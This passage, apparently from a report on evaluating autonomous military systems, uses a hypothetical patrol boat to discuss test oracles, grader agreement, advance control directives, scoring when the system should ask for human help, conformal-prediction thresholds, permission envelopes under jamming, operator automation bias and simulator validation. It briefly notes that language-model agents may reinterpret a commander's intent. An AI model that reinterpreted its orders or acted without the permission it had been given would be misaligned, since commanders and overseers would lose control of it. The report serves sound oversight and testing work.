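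After seeing the boat block the channel, the navy would probably add a rule against sinking anything there. The rule would improve the boat, but the channel case would no longer test whether the software can follow a purpose, because the software could pass by obeying the rule. Testers therefore need a supply of conflicts that the developers haven't seen.

### Deciding whether the boat was right

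*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains the test oracle with a small program that identifies leap years. Given 1900, the program answers that it was not a leap year. To check that answer, the oracle needs the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Anyone can look that rule up, but no such rule exists for the dinghy. The test oracle problem is that testers can see what the boat did but may have no authoritative way to decide whether it was correct.

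*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the problem as especially acute for software agents built on language models, because several responses to the same request may be equally acceptable. A check has to accept any of them and still catch real failures. The same is true for the patrol boat, whatever kind of software steers it.

A fixed answer key is the simplest oracle. For the 02:00 attack, the tester writes "intercept" beforehand and compares the boat's response with it. The key takes little effort to use, and engineers can apply the same one to every software version and run thousands of simulated attacks overnight. It works badly for the dinghy, because it would fail a boat that found a good solution the tester hadn't thought of.

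The key also depends on who wrote it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that even ordinary software has a single true standard of correct behaviour, since engineers may disagree about what is correct. For practical purposes, it lets the author of a code change decide. The military equivalent is to let the commander who issued the order decide. This makes it clear who has authority over the key, but a good score then shows only that the boat follows that commander's intent.

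Testers can instead check whether the boat follows a set of rules throughout a run. One rule might be that whenever the boat receives the recall signal, it must turn for home within a minute and use no force afterwards. Checking only the end of the run would miss a boat that left the box for ten minutes and came back. Any course of action that follows the rules passes, so the tester doesn't have to list every good way of handling the dinghy.

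Some rules, called "metamorphic relations", specify how behaviour should change between two runs when the tester changes the situation. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) includes them among the ways to depend less on one absolute oracle, meaning a single standard for the correct result. For example, if the tester repeats an attack with a fishing boat beside the attack craft, the patrol boat should not become readier to use force. The tester can check this without knowing the ideal action in either run.

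The rules must also require action, because a patrol boat that stayed at its pier would break none of the limits on force. Comparing the two runs will not catch a mistake the boat makes in both. Checking whether several companies' software agrees would not be enough either, because the programs might share an error. The 2026 paper makes a similar point about programs that agree with one another, so its researchers added a separate human audit.

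For cases that need judgment, the best available way to decide whether the boat acted correctly is probably to have a panel of commanders grade it blind. Each officer reads the order, writes down what the boat should do, and then watches a replay up to the moment of decision. The replay should hide the outcome, the software version, and whether software or a human crew was in control. Including runs by human crews shows how often the panel fails them.

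Panels are slow and expensive, and graders can be generous. In three of the matches reported in the battalion experiment, the subordinate had made a substantially different decision, but the commander approved of the reasoning. Without those and the coincidences, the score falls from about half to 34%. A panel should therefore grade the action and the reasoning separately, where the software leaves a usable record of its reasoning. It makes sense to check the limits automatically on every run, use answer keys where the order determines the right answer, and save the officers' time for situations like the dinghy and the channel.

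### When experienced officers disagree

The simplest measure of agreement between graders is the share of runs on which they gave the same grade. This share can be misleadingly high when most runs are easy. Suppose two officers each grade the same 100 runs, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They agree on 85 passes and 5 failures, or 90% of the runs. But two officers who assigned grades at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of runs on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

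Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 15 runs that at least one officer marked as a fail, both did so on only five, and those 15 runs matter most. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement in larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing grades and graded scales. Testers should report agreement separately for the settled, open and conflict cases, because many easy runs can hide disagreement over the hard ones.

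Experienced officers disagree about the use of force. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested judgments of proportionality, the legal principle that forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage gained. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 234 American and Israeli officers, 289 academic experts and 960 US citizens answered questions about acceptable harm to civilians in two wartime scenarios. The officers and academics understood the principle in the abstract and responded to the relevant factors, but their judgments did not reasonably converge. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, so a weapon's grade could depend on the nationality of the officers on the panel.

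Two scenarios are a small sample, and officers would probably agree more readily about whether to block a channel than about how many deaths are excessive. Still, a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance on proportionality. If so, a tester can't settle the grade by hiring better experts.

When the panel splits, testers should ask the officers for their reasons, because the right response depends on the cause. If the officers read the order differently, testers should rewrite it and repeat the trial. This can happen even with standard military terms, whose meaning some commanders and subordinates disagreed about in the battalion experiment. If the officers read the order the same way but weigh the risks differently, there is no single correct answer, and testers should accept any action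 that a substantial part of the panel defends. A majority vote would turn a three-to-two split into a pass and hide the dispute from the officials who have to approve the weapon.

The issuing commander can also replace the disputed judgment with a limit. Under the 200-metre rule, the boat may not use force when the fisherman is that close, so it never has to weigh his life against a ferry terminal. Some attack craft will get through as a result. Amichai Cohen, a program director at the Israel Democracy Institute, suggests judging proportionality by the process before an attack and the investigation after it. A tester could similarly check whether the patrol boat took a closer look before using force, even when the panel can't agree on whether it should have used force.

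### Recording decisions in advance

Devitt proposes that commanders make these judgments before deployment and record them in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would work through possible situations with lawyers, simulation specialists, decision scientists, and technical and operational experts. Simulators would slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, so people could think through each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so people stayed attentive.

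The resulting document would describe the system and the conditions it can handle, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, recovery of damaged equipment and record-keeping. In the field, the system would compare what it sensed with the situations in the directive, carry out the decision recorded for the matching one, and give the commander a log once communications were restored.

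For the patrol boat, the commander would work through the dinghy and blocked-channel scenarios in a simulator weeks before the patrol and record what the boat should do in each. Testers could then compare the boat's behavior with the decisions of the person accountable for the result. The quality of those decisions would depend on the commander's preparation. Devitt notes that in medicine, a directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts. A commander who had seen only simulations in which the boat did well would not have made an informed decision.

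Devitt proposes a method but reports no trial of it, and leaves the detailed legal and ethical requirements to each state. One objection is that nobody can foresee enough cases. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether a ferry is moving or a person is in the water, give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. An enemy will also look for situations that the planners missed. Developers of self-driving cars have faced a milder version of this problem, since no enemy is trying to defeat their cars. According to Schraagen, companies had invested more than $100 billion in such cars since 2010, but there was still no end to the unusual cases that confuse them.

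Devitt gives some of the strongest evidence for the objection. Advance care directives have existed since the 1970s and have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a large body of research has not linked them to the outcomes that matter. Patients' choices shift as their condition changes, and few conversations cover the combinations of illness and treatment that actually occur. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

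She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to the functions for which planning is feasible. Patients may also change their minds about what they agreed to, a problem that doesn't arise with machines. The commander then doesn't need to foresee everything, because the patrol boat could use force only in situations that the directive covers, and otherwise follow and warn. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends a similar approach, task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks and add more as its performance justifies them.

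This reply works only if the boat can detect when it is in a situation the directive doesn't cover. If its software mistakes the blocked-channel case for an ordinary attack, it will carry out the wrong decision with high confidence. Devitt acknowledges that making AI aware of its own unreliability may be intractable. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) also warns that agents built on language models may reinterpret the commander's intent as they divide a goal into steps, so Devitt's assurance that the machine won't change the decision is weaker for them.

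Restriction also gives up some of the ability armed forces wanted from these weapons, to act usefully when the plan no longer fits. A boat that only follows and warns in unfamiliar situations is unlikely to start a disaster, but it may fail to prevent one. To measure how serious this is for a given directive, testers can ask a second team that hasn't read it to write new situations for the same harbour. They can then count how many of these the directive fails to cover, and in how many of those the boat detects the gap.

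## Scoring when the system should ask and when it should not

After officers have settled what the patrol boat should do in each situation, testers have to judge whether it asked for help at the right moments. They can't do this by counting call-backs, because a boat whose software can't ask at all would get the best score.

A fairer score is based on decision points, the moments in a trial when the software must choose between going ahead and asking. Before the trial, officers sort these into decisions that the order settles and decisions that should go to a human. The order settles the attack at 02:00, so asking about it counts as a needless call-back. If the software goes ahead at the blocked channel, which should go to a human, that counts as a missed call-back.

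Suppose two companies' boats each face the same 1,000 decision points, of which 40 should go to a human:

| | System A | System B | A boat that never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 (6%) | 10 (1%) | 0 |
| Requests it was right to make | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Missed call-backs | 10 of 40 (25%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Needless call-backs | 30 of 960 (3.1%) | 2 of 960 (0.2%) | 0 |
| All errors | 40 | 34 | 40 |

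System B asks a sixth as often as System A, and when it asks, it is usually right to. But it went ahead alone in 32 of the 40 situations that needed a human. The total error count doesn't show this, because B has the lowest total and A ties with the boat that never asks. The order settles 96% of the decision points, so any score that weights all points equally mostly measures the easy ones. Testers should separately report the share of situations needing a human in which the system didn't ask, and the share of the others in which it did. They should also give the size of each group, because 40 cases give only a rough estimate.

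### Weighting errors by harm

To rank the boats with a single number, someone has to decide how many needless call-backs are as bad as one missed call-back. A needless call-back takes up an operator's time, delays the boat and may reveal its position to anyone listening for radio signals. A missed one may sink a fishing boat. If one missed call-back counts as much as *w* needless ones, the total cost is *w* × missed + needless:

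| *w* | Never asks | System B | System A | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 34 | 40 | 960 |
| 10 | 400 | 322 | 130 | 960 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 3,202 | 1,030 | 960 |

System A scores better than System B if a missed call-back is weighted more than about 1.3 times as heavily as a needless one. If the weight is above 93, a boat that asks about everything scores better than both, but only if its operator doesn't become less careful as the number of requests grows.

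A single weight still treats every missed call-back alike. Suppose 4 of the 40 situations involve force against a craft that may have people aboard, and officials give each of these a weight of 100 and the other 36 a weight of 5. If System A's ten misses include three of the grave cases, its penalty is 300 + 35 + 30 = 365. If System B catches all four, its penalty is 160 + 2 = 162, and B is now the better boat. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how software agents estimate their own uncertainty, similarly recommends separate calibration for decisions whose failures have different consequences. Officials should fix the weights before the trial, because anyone who knows the results can find weights that favour the boat they prefer.

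### Moving the confidence threshold

A common way to make software ask is to set a confidence threshold below which it calls back. The patrol boat's software might assign 0.7 to intercepting and 0.2 to following. With a threshold of 0.6 it intercepts, and with a threshold of 0.8 it asks. Raising the threshold generally reduces missed call-backs and increases needless ones. Systems A and B could be the same software with different thresholds, so testers should try several settings and plot one error rate against the other. One product is clearly better only if it has fewer missed call-backs at the same rate of needless ones across the settings a commander might use.

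Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, measured this trade-off in a simulated grid world where a language model chooses a robot's moves as it fetches and places objects. They set a target for the share of missions the robot should plan correctly, counting help from a human who always answers correctly:

| Target | Steps at which the robot asked | Missions planned correctly, with help | Missions planned without any help |
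|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 97.6% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 99.0% | 38.3% |

Moving from the loosest target to the strictest reduced failures from 3% of missions to 1%, but the share of missions that needed no help fell from 92% to 38%. That may be worthwhile in a kitchen. For a weapon behind enemy jamming, about six missions in ten would reach a point where the software requested help and couldn't get it.

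A threshold also works only if the software's confidence drops in situations it can't handle. Before Wang and colleagues trained their language model for the task, it assigned high confidence to wrong actions, so the robot had to ask at every step to meet its target.

### Calibrated asking in civilian robotics

The targets in that experiment come from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with language models. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The language model lists up to four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a confidence score.

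The calibration step decides which options are worth keeping. The researchers collected 400 example situations, labelled the correct option in each, and recorded how much confidence the model had given it. Each example's error score is 1 minus that confidence. To keep the correct option in at least 85% of new situations, one sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes number ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where N is the number of examples, ε is the tolerated failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, that is the 341st score. If it is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. When one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person. The guarantee is

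P(correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off so they could reuse one calibration set and still be 99% sure of achieving the promised rate.

The guarantee holds even with a weak language model, because the robot then keeps more options and asks more often. At a target of 85%, the kitchen robot asked in 67% of trials with one model and in 86% with a weaker one. With the stronger model, it chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

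For a weapon, this guarantee is weaker than it looks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that it is "marginal", which means it holds on average over all situations. A target of 95% allows 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but only 40 of the patrol boat's 1,000 decisions need a human. A boat that handled the other 960 correctly and never asked about anything would meet the target. Testers would have to calibrate separately on the situations that need a human. Collecting hundreds of those would be hard because each one takes so much work to write and grade.

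Later researchers have improved the method. Wang and colleagues trained the language model to leave fewer wrong options in the set, which cut requests from 12.7% of steps to 9.7% at the 95% target. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) separated two reasons for asking. Their robot arm predicts the outcomes of several movements and compares them with the instruction. If more than one outcome might be what the user wants, it asks which. If none would work, it asks a person to take over. A patrol boat likewise needs a different answer when it can't tell which of two craft to follow than when it has no safe way to reach either.

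Yuan and colleagues also counted both the times the arm acted and failed and the times it asked unnecessarily. On ambiguous instructions, asking for clarification raised the success rate by 15% over an earlier method that relied on the software's confidence. However, this result comes from 40 trials with cups and blocks, and the situations came from the same source as the calibration examples.

### When the guarantee lapses

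Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration examples and the new situations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The method can perform badly when this assumption fails. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of software that predicts kidney disease, four of five models met a 90% target for keeping the correct answer on patients from the original data source, but all five kept it only 21% to 25% of the time on patients from a different source.

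A planner can work well even after its guarantee has lapsed. Wang and colleagues calibrated theirs with keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and it planned 98% of them correctly. But the kinds of task were the same, and nobody was trying to confuse the robot. Some methods adapt to change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes one that met its target in most of 100 altered test environments, while the standard method missed it in a significant number. Those environments mixed familiar kinds of images in new proportions, which is easier to handle than new kinds of images.

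In war, the enemy has good reason to break this assumption deliberately. If engineers calibrate the patrol boat against last summer's attack craft, the enemy may build something different by winter. The standard method doesn't detect the change, so the boat could go on acting with the same confidence and making as few requests as before.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that engineers can also invalidate the guarantee by adjusting safety margins after calibration, because the system may then behave differently and meet different situations. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues recalibrated their robot after it had learned from human corrections. A test report should state the software version and the conditions that the calibration covered, and nobody should quote the percentage without them.

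### When nobody can answer

The kitchen robot had a person to ask, but a patrol boat with a dead link does not, so it needs a third option, which is to hold or stop. Holding might mean following a craft without using force, and stopping might mean breaking off and going home. Civilian planners have a simple version of this, in which a person halts the robot if the correct action isn't among the options it offers.

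A kitchen robot can stop with little harm, but a boat that stops in a dredged channel blocks ferries, and an aeroplane can't stop in midair. The order should therefore define what holding means in each phase of the mission and how long it may last.

Testers can run each decision point three times, with a working link, a dead link and a slow one. If the order settles the decision, the boat should act in all three runs. Otherwise, it should ask if the link works and hold or stop if it doesn't. The most worrying result, which trials with reliable radio would never reveal, is a boat that asks when the link works but goes ahead when the link is dead. This is a missed call-back, because the boat acted without permission on a decision it had referred to the commander when the link worked.

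Losing the link also changes the weights. System A's 30 needless requests would become 30 needless holds, with no operator to release the boat, and one of those holds might come while an attack craft is closing on a ferry. If the link is slow, an answer that arrives after 90 seconds may approve an interception that was safe when the boat sent its request but is now unsafe because a dinghy has drifted in. The software therefore has to check that the answer still fits the situation.

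### Shrinking and restoring permissions

Links and sensors also recover, sometimes for only a moment. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed a rule: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." When a required condition fails, the permission envelope should shrink at once. It should widen again only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has approved it again.

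Without such a rule, the software may switch rapidly between permissions when its evidence stays close to a threshold. A thermostat avoids the same problem by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so small changes in between do nothing. Oktenli also proposes that developers list what must be true before each class of action and tie every restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track or the software version changed before the weapon acted, the old permission would no longer apply.

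Testers would plot the permission envelope against time, next to a record of what the sensors could really see. Suppose the patrol boat may intercept only while it can see that nobody is near the target, and that after losing sight it needs 60 seconds of clear view and agreement from its radar. A correct run through drifting smoke would look like this:

| Time | Camera view | Most the boat may do |
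|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Clear | Intercept |
| 40 s | Smoke hides the target | Follow and warn |
| 70 s | Clear for two seconds, then smoke again | Follow and warn |
| 110 s | Clear from now on | Follow and warn |
| 170 s | Clear for 60 seconds, and the radar agrees | Intercept |

A faulty boat might regain permission to intercept at 70 seconds because of a two-second gap in the smoke. If it didn't use force in those two seconds, a tester who looked only at its actions would miss the fault, but the plot would show it. Testers can also use the plot to measure how quickly the envelope shrank, how long the boat held a permission that its evidence no longer supported, and how often the envelope changed. According to Oktenli, Manual 5000.101 already requires tests under electronic attack and in degraded states, but doesn't make it standard to record the permission state over time.

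Oktenli argues against letting a weapon keep its full permissions under jamming, even though an enemy who knows the rule could jam continuously to avoid attack. Full permissions wouldn't defeat the jamming, he says, and would only let the weapon use force when its identification of the target is uncertain. He would have designers plan a minimum set of useful functions in advance, so that a weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, track the target, relay data or return to a set area. The weapon would lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence had failed, so it might still attack some kinds of target if readings from several of its own sensors agreed.

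This reply justifies the caution, but a weapon that tracks a target without attacking it still lets the target go for the moment. Slow recovery also helps an enemy who interferes intermittently, because each short burst restarts the wait. Oktenli has the opposite worry, that intermittent interference could restore permissions too early. An enemy could therefore exploit a recovery time that is either too short or too long. He leaves the recovery time to be set for each mission, since a short-range defence against a mass attack can't wait as long as a munition flying near civilians. He reports no trials. A useful trial would repeat the same attacks with several recovery times and count both the wrongful engagements and the targets that escaped.

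### Whether the human's answers help

All these scores assume that the human answers correctly, and Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on this assumption. If the patrol boat's operators were right only 80% of the time, they would give wrong answers to 6 of System A's 30 justified requests. System A also failed to ask about 10 difficult decisions, so 16 of the 40 would lack a sound human judgment.

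People can trust software too much, which researchers call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. Both have led to deaths. Over-trust played a part when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

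Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then offered advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let the cadets change their answers. Using a statistical model, they estimated that cadets had about an 8% chance of switching to the algorithm's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

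In the same experiment, cadets reportedly rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to count cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. The number of trials behind it is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with advice from the algorithm. The design also couldn't measure whether people notice a problem when the software doesn't prompt them, which is the position an operator is in when the weapon fails to call back as it should.

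Experienced personnel may be more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but less averse when the system gave explanations. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that his team found no automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

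Neither experiment reproduces a long shift of repeated requests. The closest figures come from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. But when testers faced dangerous commands, Hyrax reports, they caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker caught 89%. Anthropic was explaining why it had made automatic checking the default, so it had an interest in the comparison, and approving a computer command feels less serious than approving a strike. Still, if naval operators tired in the same way, a boat that asked about all 1,000 decisions might get real scrutiny for only a handful of the 40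 that needed it. A needless call-back therefore takes up time and makes the next justified one less useful.

Time pressure may do further damage. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, people under time pressure relied more heavily on the advice and their results suffered more, though they didn't follow wrong advice more often. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that she argued the person deciding often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation.

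The options a request offers matter too. War on the Rocks (2026) describes how AI-generated target lists can leave out alternatives before any reviewer sees them, so that approval becomes a formality. Its example, the reported use of the Israeli targeting system Lavender, is disputed, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. But a tester can easily check whether a request leaves out alternatives. A boat that asks "Intercept: yes or no?" leaves out following the craft, warning it and waiting.

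Testers have focused more on the machine than on the operator. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that an operator's presence doesn't by itself amount to oversight. They left how to test supervision for later research.

Testers can send recorded call-backs to operators who have a realistic workload, a time limit and the same screen they would use at sea, and make the boat's preferred option wrong in some of the call-backs. They can then compare the operators' answers with the commanders' blind judgment and with what the boat would have done without asking. Suppose the operators answer 24 of System A's 30 justified requests correctly, and the boat's own first choice would have been right in 18. Asking has then produced six more correct decisions. But if the operators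 are just as error-prone on the 30 needless requests, where the boat was right every time, they will get six of those wrong, which cancels the gain.

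## Training and testing in simulation

A navy could send its patrol boat out every night for a year without meeting an attack craft in the dredged channel. In a simulator, testers can stage that encounter as often as they like and vary one detail at a time. They know which craft are crewed, and nobody drowns if the boat makes a mistake. A simulator can also create conditions that are impossible to stage outdoors. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reports that a simulator let F-35 fighters face denser enemy threats than open-air trials could provide.

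Testers can also use simulation to check their own tools. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to compare systems that detect, track and identify drones. The team fed simulated results into their scoring system before using it in two field trials. The patrol boat's testers could likewise invent runs with known missed call-backs and check that their scoring software counts them.

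A simulator contains only what its builders put into it. If simulated craft vanish when they sink, the patrol boat will never block the channel with a wreck, no matter how many times the simulation is run. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. US law, as summarised in *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (2016), forbids the test office from basing an operational assessment on modelling and simulation alone.

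### Separate simulators for training and testing

During training, the software runs thousands of simulated patrols, and engineers or an automatic procedure adjust it based on the results. During a test, the software stays fixed while testers record what it does. Developers often train software in simulation before putting it on real hardware, as in the air combat programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

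Training and testing the software in the same simulator inflates its test results. Suppose the artists who drew the simulated harbour gave every crewed boat a lit cabin lamp. The software may learn that a dark boat is uncrewed, because that rule always works in training. If testers then create 500 new encounters in the same simulator, the rule will still work, because the new crewed boats will also have lit lamps. A score of 99% would partly measure how well the software had learned the artists' habits. At sea, the software would mistake a fishing boat with a failed lamp for an uncrewed target.

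Testers who suspect a quirk in the simulator, such as one involving the lamps on the crewed boats, can switch off the lamps, change nothing else, and see whether the patrol boat becomes more likely to use force. To find quirks that nobody suspects, they need a second simulator built by other people. Even then, the two simulators may share a fault if both teams bought the same graphics engine or copied the same radar model.

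The autonomy guidebook recommends independent simulators owned by the government, which keeps the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. It also recommends running the weapon's actual software inside the simulator where practical. This requires the developer's cooperation, so the government should secure access in the contract. Disputes over intellectual property and software licences contributed to delays with the F-35's simulator, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*.

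Running the actual software can also limit how fast a simulation may go because, according to the guidebook, some decision software works properly only in real time. If the simulated harbour runs ten times faster than normal but the boat's software doesn't, a simulated 90-second wait for the commander's answer gives the software only nine seconds to work. It may then miss a deadline that it would have met at sea.

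### Which data developers may see

Separate simulators don't help much if developers can keep adjusting their software until it passes the test. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 deals with this by distinguishing four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | Source | May developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | Check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | The same population as the training data | Yes |
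| Test | Assess the trained model's capabilities and limitations | Possibly the same population again | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Judge operational performance on unseen examples | No example in common with the other three | No |

The manual bars testers from using the training set to evaluate operational performance. A good score on the shared test set is modest evidence, because its examples may come from the same population as the training set and so contain the same lamps. The independent test set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include both familiar and new conditions, and it should grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data.

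These rules leave two gaps for a weapon that is supposed to follow intent. First, the independent set may consist of synthetic data, and the manual forbids shared examples but not a shared simulator, so testers could obey the rule and still test the boat in the simulator where it trained. Second, a new example can easily repeat a problem the boat has already trained on. If the developers used a blocked-channel case with a red attack craft, the same case with a grey one would count as new. Testers should withhold whole types of conflict from training, such as every case in which a permitted action would close the port.

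Once the software has been changed to handle a withheld case, that case no longer tests how the weapon responds to an unfamiliar conflict. This would happen to the channel case once the navy added a rule about it. Testers should keep used cases to check later software versions and write new conflicts to withhold in their place.

### Choosing the scenarios

The way testers choose scenarios determines what they can claim from the results. One option is to sample from the missions they expect. If they expect 30% of patrols to take place in fog, about 30% of the simulated patrols should too. They can then estimate how often the boat will make mistakes on the expected missions, if the forecast and the simulator are accurate. The estimate doesn't apply to a different harbour or a new kind of attack craft.

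Combinatorial testing covers interactions between conditions, including those that seldom occur together. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, a dead link or a nearby fishing boat, have 1,024 possible combinations. Testers can cover every pair of conditions, with each one present or absent, in as few as six runs, because each run covers 45 pairings. If the weapon passes, they can say that no pair of conditions made it fail in those runs. They could still miss a failure that occurs only when fog, a dead link and a fishing boat are all present. They could also miss an occasional failure if the software doesn't always act the same way in the same situation.

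Testers can also search for failures. A program might move a fishing boat closer to the target, ten metres at a time, to find where the patrol boat's decision changes, then run more cases around that point. The autonomy guidebook calls this boundary testing and suggests using it to decide which cases to repeat in live trials. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the software random and unexpected inputs, such as a position report that puts the boat on land.

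A search can prove that a failure is possible in the simulator, but it can't measure how often the failure will happen, because the program deliberately picks runs that are likely to go wrong. If 50 of 1,000 runs in a search end badly, the failure rate on ordinary patrols may be far below 5%. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the boat is safe, since a better search might have found some. A failure may also come from a flaw in the simulator. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, notes that engineers need ways to determine when simulated failures are likely to happen in real operations.

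### Building the cases that need a call-back

Random sampling rarely produces the situations in which the boat should ask. If the blocked-channel conflict arose once in 5,000 ordinary patrols, a thousand randomly chosen patrols would have an 82% chance of not including it. The boat could finish all of them without missing a call-back, and the testers would learn nothing about how it handles the blocked channel.

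Testers therefore have to build these cases deliberately and model whatever makes them difficult. For the channel, the simulator needs water depths, wrecks that stay where they sink, and ferries that can't sail over them. A simulator designed to test navigation and interception may have none of these.

The boat might pass a single test by luck, so it needs to be tested on several variations. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes testing a decision-support agent on families of simulated scenarios. Each family keeps the same mission template and randomises the details that matter, such as when authority arrives relative to a deadline and where the forbidden step falls in an otherwise permissible sequence. For the patrol boat, the commander's answer might arrive a minute before the last chance to intercept, five seconds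 after it, or never. The attack craft might enter the channel at the start of the encounter, or only after the boat has begun a lawful pursuit in open water.

Each family should also include near-identical cases in which the order makes the right action clear. If the attack craft is beside the channel instead of in it, the boat should intercept without asking. Without such cases, software that asks whenever it detects a channel would get a perfect score. Built cases show how the boat handles a type of conflict, but testers need other evidence, such as harbour traffic records, to estimate how often that conflict will occur.

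### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines three checks that officials need before they rely on a simulator. Verification determines whether the simulator matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. The word has a different meaning in "validation dataset", which is data that developers use to adjust a model. Accreditation is the official certification that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose.

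The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) sets out nine steps, taken from a handbook by the Institute for Defense Analyses. For the patrol boat, they might look like this:

1. State the intended use, such as estimating how often the boat misses a call-back in this harbour at night.
2. Choose what to measure, such as the distance at which the boat detects a small craft.
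3. List the conditions that could affect the measurements, such as waves, smoke and the size of the craft.
4. Decide how close the simulator must come to reality, perhaps within 10% on detection distance.
5. Estimate how much data it will take to show this.
6. Run the simulator, test the real boat, correct the simulator, and repeat until it is accurate enough.
7. Verify that the final version does what its designers intended.
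8. Validate it by measuring the remaining differences from real-world data.
9. Decide whether it is acceptable for the intended use.

As with the weights for errors, officials should set the tolerance in step four before they see any results. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) adds stricter rules for operational testing. Engineers may not validate a simulator with the data they used to create, fit or train it. For example, if they adjusted the simulated radar until it matched recordings from 40 nights, they need recordings from other nights to validate it. The operational test agency, not the developer, decides whether to accredit the simulator, and may do so only after verification and validation are complete for the conditions it wants to examine.

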